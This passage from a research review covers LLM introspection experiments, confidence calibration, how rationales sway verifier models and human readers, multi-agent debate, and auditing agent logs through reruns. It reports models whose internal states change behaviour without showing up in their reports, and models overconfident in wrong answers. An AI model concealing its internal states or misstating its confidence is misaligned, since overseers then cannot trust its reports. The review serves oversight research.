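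The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. It also did about as well (18% of 50 trials) when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it was probably not claiming an injection just so it could mention the concept. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

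Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to agents that reread their own work. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference came from the activations. A model rereading its own transcript may therefore have a sense of whether it would have written those words, which an outside reader can't have. Whether it can use this sense to find a doubtful step in a calculation is unknown.

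### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapted the test for models that also process images. These models had to distinguish an injected concept from one shown in an image. The first two rows below are from Lederman and Mahowald. They give results at the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies.

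| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | None |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

Most of these models detected an injection far more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept if it could partly identify it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. Correct names may come later, as the injected vector pushes the model towards the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that detection and naming depend on largely separate parts of Gemma-3-27B.

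Some of the reports reflect a bias towards saying yes. At one setting, Qwen3-235B also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald found that at other layers it was clearly more likely to report one in itself, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or just react to anything unusual. In some trials they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, they could not reliably tell the first two apart. Gemma-3-27B also failed this test, although in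 the image experiment it often recognised that an injected concept was not in the picture. It may be better at ruling out a picture as the source of a concept than at ruling out a strange instruction.

Singh and colleagues found a more basic flaw in a different kind of experiment, in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

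Training and prompts strongly affect what a model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma-3-27B could not tell injections from controls before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, suppressing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by including in the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no relevant signal.

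An internal state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain that changed what a model did. They could still detect the state in the activations where the model formed its answer. Yet in all but one comparison, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials. In the exception, the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

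*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that models' privileged access to their own states is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Even the successful injection experiments provide little evidence about whether a report such as "I was unsure about step 3" is accurate. An injection is a large, artificial disturbance, while a model split 55–45 between two numbers is operating normally. A user also needs to know which step was doubtful, and models are much worse at reporting what is odd than at reporting that something is odd.

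### Stated confidence after reasoning

The self-report that agents use most is a confidence score, such as "85% sure". Its usefulness depends on calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if, for example, its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its scores discriminate if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. ROC-AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the errors.

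Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether longer reasoning improves discrimination. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and made it continue by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop early. For comparison, they measured semantic entropy, which uses no self-report. The model answers ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

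$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when all ten agree and rises as they scatter.

| Questions and method | Tokens | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, confidence without reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All, confidence after about 200 tokens | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All, semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Facts, confidence without reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, confidence after about 200 tokens | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
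| Facts, semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy but made confidence much more informative. An example in the paper shows how this can happen. Asked where Charles Babbage was born, the model suggests Cambridge, considers London and returns to Cambridge, so its hesitation is already in the text when it gives a confidence score.

Podolak and Verma checked this by having GPT-4o-mini read the chain of thought and estimate how likely the model was to give each possible answer. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the spread of those estimates predicted errors almost as well as the model's own confidence (0.841 compared with 0.851). The model's confidence therefore added little to what another reader could work out from the chain of thought.

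The evidence doesn't establish Podolak and Verma's further conclusion that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty. On factual questions, the model's confidence was already better than chance without reasoning. Its scores also correlated with the reader's at only 0.57, so the two were not making identical judgments. A model may also have information about its uncertainty that it has never learned to put into words.

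Further reasoning doesn't always help. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested models that already reasoned before answering, and measured expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

Calibration error measures the gap between accuracy and average confidence within groups of answers sorted by confidence. The models often claimed more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. On GPQA, increasing the reasoning effort from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose by much more, because the models became surer of their wrong answers.

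The two papers are compatible because Podolak and Verma mainly compared some reasoning with none, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of it. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning can make alternative answers explicit, but a longer chain may just add arguments for an answer the model has already chosen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence tracks correctness better in reasoning models than in others, but overconfidence grows as tasks get harder.

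### Reasoning about one's own trace

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve its confidence estimates by examining its own reasoning, a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. The model first gives an answer and a confidence score. In a new session, it then receives that reasoning and answer, looks for flaws, and gives a new confidence score without changing the answer.

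In one example, the model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When it reviewed its answer, it wrote that the answer was based on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

The review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prompts to find flaws reduced the average error, especially on SimpleQA, while a neutral prompt to reconsider slightly increased it.

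Some of this gain may come from lowering every score. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 50 are right, a calibration error of 40 points. If the review cuts every score to 60%, the error falls to 10 points, but the scores still don't show which answers are wrong. Podolak and Verma measured discrimination, which would show whether the review had identified the weak answers.

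Despite its name, the method does not require introspection. The second session has only the text of the first, so another model could do the same review.

### Which corrections need self-knowledge

Many corrections in a reflection loop need only a second reading. If step 3 subtracts 35 from the emeralds, the mistake conflicts with the wording of the problem, and any capable reader can find it. The same is true of a missing requirement, a contradiction between two steps, or a tool error that the agent left out of its report. A developer can give these checks to a fresh session or a different model, which may be less inclined to accept the original text.

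Self-knowledge would help when an agent presents a guess as fact. For example, an agent may be unsure of the order of a function's arguments but write the call without comment. A reviewer who doesn't know the function can't tell that the line needs checking. If the agent could report its uncertainty, it could look up that function instead of every function it calls.

Even if a model can't report its own uncertainty, the developer can measure it by rerunning the model from the same point. If the model has a 55% chance of writing one order and a 45% chance of writing the other, ten reruns will produce both more than 99% of the time. If the model could report its uncertainty accurately, the developer wouldn't need those reruns. Reruns can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, but the model would probably have no uncertainty to report in that case either.

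An agent would also need self-knowledge to report accurately whether a hint or a peer's answer had changed its own answer. Llama's result on hints is a reason to rerun the question without the hint or the peer's answer instead of relying on the agent's report.

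## What rationales do for the verifiers and people who read them

A rationale can influence its reader whether or not it records how the model reached the answer. In a common design for question-answering systems, one model call, the reasoner, proposes an answer and a rationale, and another, the verifier, reads both alongside the evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the answer. Developers give the verifier the rationale because they expect it to help.

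### Changing only the rationale

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested that expectation on 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each question, they kept the evidence and the proposed answer the same and varied the rationale. The verifier, a DeepSeek model, received one of five things:

- no rationale
- the reasoner's original rationale
- a paraphrase of the original
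- a version with a key detail, such as a name or date, replaced by a wrong one
- a version that pointed to a different answer.

It then gave a final answer and a yes-or-no judgment of support. The original rationales did not make its answers more accurate. It gave 250 right answers without a rationale and 249 with one. Faulty rationales had a much larger effect on its judgments of support. The table shows how often its judgment with a faulty rationale differed from its judgment with the original one, as a range over three sets of questions.

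| Rationale | Asked only about the answer | Also told to check the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0–2.5% | 1–4% |
| Wrong detail | 10–17.5% | 34–55% |
| Points to another answer | 14–22% | 35–51% |

Running the same input twice changed 1.5% of judgments, so paraphrasing had little or no effect. A verifier told to check the rationale should object to a faulty one, so developers would want many of the changes under that instruction. A faulty rationale still changed 10% to 22% of judgments when the instructions mentioned only the answer, even though it shouldn't matter in that case.

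In one case, a verifier rejected a correct answer because the rationale misidentified Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York. Rejecting it is reasonable if a user will read the rationale, but a mistake if the system passes on only the answer. If the verifier returns only a yes or no, the developer can't tell whether the answer or the rationale was at fault.

Zhang and Wu therefore asked the verifier for three judgments on 100 of the questions: whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the rationale agreed with the evidence (which they call being "faithful"), and whether the whole output was acceptable. When the rationale contained a wrong detail, the verifier still judged that the evidence supported 90% of the answers, but it accepted only 12% of the rationales and 12% of the outputs. When asked for a single judgment, the verifier had accepted 66 of these 100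 outputs, but when asked about the rationale separately, it rejected the rationale in 54 of those 66.

A human audit confirmed both kinds of mistake. Of 48 altered rationales, 42 did contain a real error. In 13 of these cases, the verifier had rejected a correct answer because of the rationale, and in 16 it had accepted the output despite the error. A second reader, who did not know the verifier's judgments, checked ten altered outputs that the verifier had accepted. The reader rejected or was unsure about nine of them. Among 100 unaltered rationales, 11 also conflicted with the evidence or the answer.

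The effect of a faulty rationale depends heavily on the verifier. When verifiers were told to check the rationale, faulty versions changed 75% to 77% of a Qwen model's judgments, 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 2% to 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. Zhang and Wu suggest that R1 may judge support directly from the evidence. They treat ignoring the rationale as a failure, which is fair if users will read it, because R1 would let most of the errors through, but ignoring a bad rationale is an advantage if the system needs only a correct answer.

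### Agreement on an answer for incompatible reasons

People who read a debate may trust an answer more when several agents support it, but those agents can give rationales that can't all be true. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. The first agent's reason is that atropine stimulates β1-adrenergic receptors. The second's is that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third's is that it inhibits acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine.

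Atropine is the right drug, but only the second agent's reason is correct. The vagus nerve slows the heart by releasing acetylcholine onto M2 receptors, and atropine blocks those receptors. A drug that worked as the third agent describes would leave more acetylcholine in place and slow the heart further. The difference could matter for a later patient with a transplanted heart, which has lost its vagus nerve supply. Atropine usually has little effect on such a heart, but the first agent's reasoning implies that it would still work.

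To look for this problem, Wang and Yang took the agents that had voted for the winning answer, split their rationales into steps, and compared every step $r$ of one agent with every step $s$ of another:

$$\mathrm{align}(r,s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } P(\text{contradiction}) > 0.7\\ \cos(e_r,e_s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vectors $e_r$ and $e_s$ represent the meaning of two steps, as in Jeripity Venkata's comparison of rationales. A small classifier estimates the probability that the steps contradict each other. The average of each step's highest score against any step in the other rationale measures how well the two agents' reasoning aligns.

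Keeping only the highest score can hide a contradiction. Suppose two agents each write a two-step rationale for atropine, first saying that the patient needs a faster heartbeat and then making a claim about how the drug works. One agent's claim is about β1 receptors and the other's is about M2 receptors, and the two claims contradict each other and score −1. But the β1 claim might score 0.6 against the other agent's statement about the heartbeat, and the method would keep the 0.6. If the software follows the published formulas, it counts a contradiction only when a step conflicts with every step in the other rationale.

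The main experiment used three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedThink-Bench. The last two rows of the table are for a structured form of debate that Wang and Yang propose as a remedy.

| Stage | MedQA, contradictions | MedQA, similarity | MedThink, contradictions | MedThink, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary debate | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% | 0.801 |
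| After ordinary debate | 3.5% | 0.787 | 5.4% | 0.769 |
| Before structured debate | 11.7% | 0.835 | 13.7% | 0.836 |
| After structured debate | 9.8% | 0.912 | 12.7% | 0.914 |

After ordinary debate, agents that agreed on an answer contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was less similar. This is the "consistency illusion" in the paper's title.

The fall in contradictions may partly reflect which questions dropped out of the measure, which needs at least two agents with the same answer. After debate, there was no such pair on 15.2% of MedQA questions, up from 0.4%, and on 14.2% of MedThink questions, up from 5.6%. These questions were probably harder, with more contradictions. Under the extreme assumption that every step on them was a contradiction, the rates after debate would have been 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than the observed rates before debate. If the missing questions had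 the same rates as independent answers, most of the fall would remain.

The drop in similarity is small, and less similar reasoning isn't necessarily worse. Two compatible reasons for an answer can support it better than one reason repeated. Wang and Yang classified the 50 least aligned cases with a correct answer on each benchmark. The agents gave different reasons that did not conflict in 23 of the MedQA cases and 18 of the MedThink cases. Contradictory premises, as in the atropine example, appeared in only two MedQA cases and one MedThink case.

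A comparison with expert reasoning is better evidence that debate made the rationales worse. On MedThink, agents that answered independently covered 88.8% of the points in the experts' reasoning, and debating agents covered 80.2%. The prompts may explain some of this difference. The first-round question included an instruction to think step by step. The second-round request did not repeat it, although a general instruction to reason in steps stayed in the context.

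### Claims, grounds and stances

In the structured debate, each agent must write a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. After reading what its peers wrote, the agent must agree with, disagree with or extend their claims, and give a reason. It may change its answer only if it finds an error in its own reasoning or a peer offers a more compelling ground. In one example, a patient had a fasting glucose of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. An agent claimed this met the criteria for diabetes, gave the diagnostic threshold of 126 mg/dL as its ground, and disagreed with a peer that had proposed insulin.

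This format raised similarity to about 0.91, and the agents failed to reach a shared answer on only 0.4% of questions. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with independent voting on both benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gain in similarity comes from the instructions, because an agent that responds to a peer's claim has to repeat much of that claim. Deleting the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" shrank the effect by only 6% to 10%, but this left the repeated content in place.

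The format may be more useful for exposing contradictions. Among the 50 least aligned correct cases, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink. A specific claim about a receptor is easier to check than a vague statement that the drug suits the patient. Wang and Yang did not test whether doctors who read these debates would catch more errors.

### Whether people rely on the right answers

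A useful rationale increases people's acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, so a rise in trust alone isn't enough to show that a rationale is useful.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions. Participants made a prediction, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had the same two ratings. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which had the most weight in the outcome, and they knew the model did not have it.

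Participants followed the model less once they had an extra rating that it lacked. Their agreement with it fell from 88.7% to 77.3% when they saw no reasoning, but only from 90.7% to 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning discourages people from using what they know. But reasoning also modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which left less to gain and may explain part of the difference.

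In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, in order to separate good reliance from bad. There were five groups of 25, and each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
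|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people a chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who read the chain were right in 60.4% of their judgments, the same as people who read arguments on both sides. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the two-sided explanation, but each figure rests on about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance.

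People were poor judges of whether the chain had helped them. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they rated it as helpful, compared with 66.7% when they rated it as unhelpful. They also accepted more answers when they rated it as helpful (86.7%, compared with 35.6%).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit of rationales for readers. In one experiment, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from a model that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, so they would have done better by always following it. Those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. They more often followed right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and replaced wrong answers with the correct one (47.5%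 compared with 27.5%). With explanations by human experts, people scored only 55.5%.

In another experiment, explanations did not help people solve visual pattern puzzles. The 27 participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing a model's answer, and 48.8% after seeing an explanation as well. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. One plausible reason for the contrast with LSAT questions is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question's wording, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. The experiments also used different models, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

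### Which errors people notice

People can check only what a rationale contains, so omissions are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, and the others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

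Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered chains from six models. Models had trouble detecting them too. A model caught 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%.

Hedged wording also led people to report errors more often than confident wording did (in 50.4% of chains versus 40.5%), but their trust in the model was about the same. Those who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound chain. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the model's verdict reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them careless, but noticing an error could equally have made them disagree.

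People sometimes prefer formats that are less helpful for checking reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats. The participants preferred plans and problems broken into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning.

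Showing people the evidence can help them check an AI answer better than giving them a model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers using a full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Both the passages and the explanation made people faster than the full document did. Accuracy was similar with the passages, but people relied too much on the explanation and were less accurate. The passages have to be shown with the answer, though, because few people inspect the evidence behind its source links, according to the survey of earlier research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

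### Readable traces and performance

There is only indirect evidence on whether making a model's reasoning easier to read makes the model worse. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations that a program had generated. Training on the raw chains gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

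A hundred participants, 25 for each type of text, rated how easily they could follow the reasoning, and those raw chains scored lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5. The summaries scored about 4.5 and the program's derivations about 4.8, though the derivations were among the worst training data.

These results show that good training text can be unpleasant to read. Bhambri and colleagues changed only the training examples, so their results don't show that a model would become less accurate if it wrote more clearly while solving a problem. Showing people a summary, as OpenAI and Google do, would avoid any trade-off, though the summary may omit a step the reader needs to check.

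*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the readability of a reasoning chain by its length, repetition and backtracking, and by whether a weaker model can continue from a partial version. Backtracking makes a chain harder to follow, but training a model to avoid it could remove useful corrections.

### What a log can support in an audit

Auditors can look for patterns in a log that distinguish good runs from bad ones. Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, did this with a team of five agents that scored school essays from 1 to 6. One agent proposed a score, three others supplied evidence, related it to the marking criteria or argued for a different score, and a judge decided. The team gave the same score as human experts on 20 of 72 essays. Two people labelled each turn by its role in the argument, such as justifying a score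 or raising an objection. In debates that reached the experts' score, agents more often justified it by the marking criteria and agreed. In the other debates, they more often proposed and challenged scores without referring to the criteria.

That pattern doesn't establish that weak justifications caused the wrong scores, since a hard essay could cause both. Khatri and colleagues therefore changed the prompts to require agents to cite the criteria, and ran the debates again. The team of agents now scored 29 essays correctly, having corrected 17 wrong scores and made 8 correct ones wrong. This is modest evidence of an improvement, since the result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036) but a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The new prompts also stopped two agents from proposing scores, so the citations may not explain the improvement.

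After the change, debates with right and wrong scores looked almost identical. Agents now justified their scores in 225 turns, up from 52, including in debates that reached the wrong score. An auditor could no longer use missing justifications as a warning sign. Any other feature of a trace could become uninformative in the same way if developers require or reward it.

A complete log does establish what the agents wrote, received and did. Questions about causes need new runs.

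| Question about a past run | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent receive the error message? | The log |
| Did any agent propose the right answer before the group rejected it? | The log |
| Does the final report match the agent's actions? | The log, compared with the report |
| Did a peer's message change the decision? | Reruns without the message |
| Did the reason the agent gave affect its decision? | Reruns with the relevant fact changed |
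| Did something the agent never mentioned affect it? | Reruns without the suspected influence |

Suppose an agent approved a payment after a peer wrote that it had checked the invoice. The log can show that the message arrived before the approval, and whether the peer had in fact opened the invoice. To test the message's effect, an auditor could restore the agent's context from just before the decision and run it 20 times with the message and 20 times without. If the agent approves the payment in 18 runs with the message and 5 without, the estimated probabilities are $p_1 = 0.90$ and $p_0 = 0.25$. As long as the message never makes approval less likely, the share of approvals that depended on it is

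$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.90-0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.72$$

The message therefore probably caused the agent to approve the payment in the original run, but the auditor can't be sure, because the agent sometimes approves the payment without it. The estimate is also rough, because there were only 20 runs of each kind.

Reruns like these require the exact context, tool results, sampling settings and model version, so the operator has to save them when the decision is made. That may not be enough with a commercial model. Zhang and Wu could record only the names under which the providers offered their models, because the providers don't disclose the exact version behind each name. If a provider has since changed the model, a rerun tests a different system from the one that made the decision.
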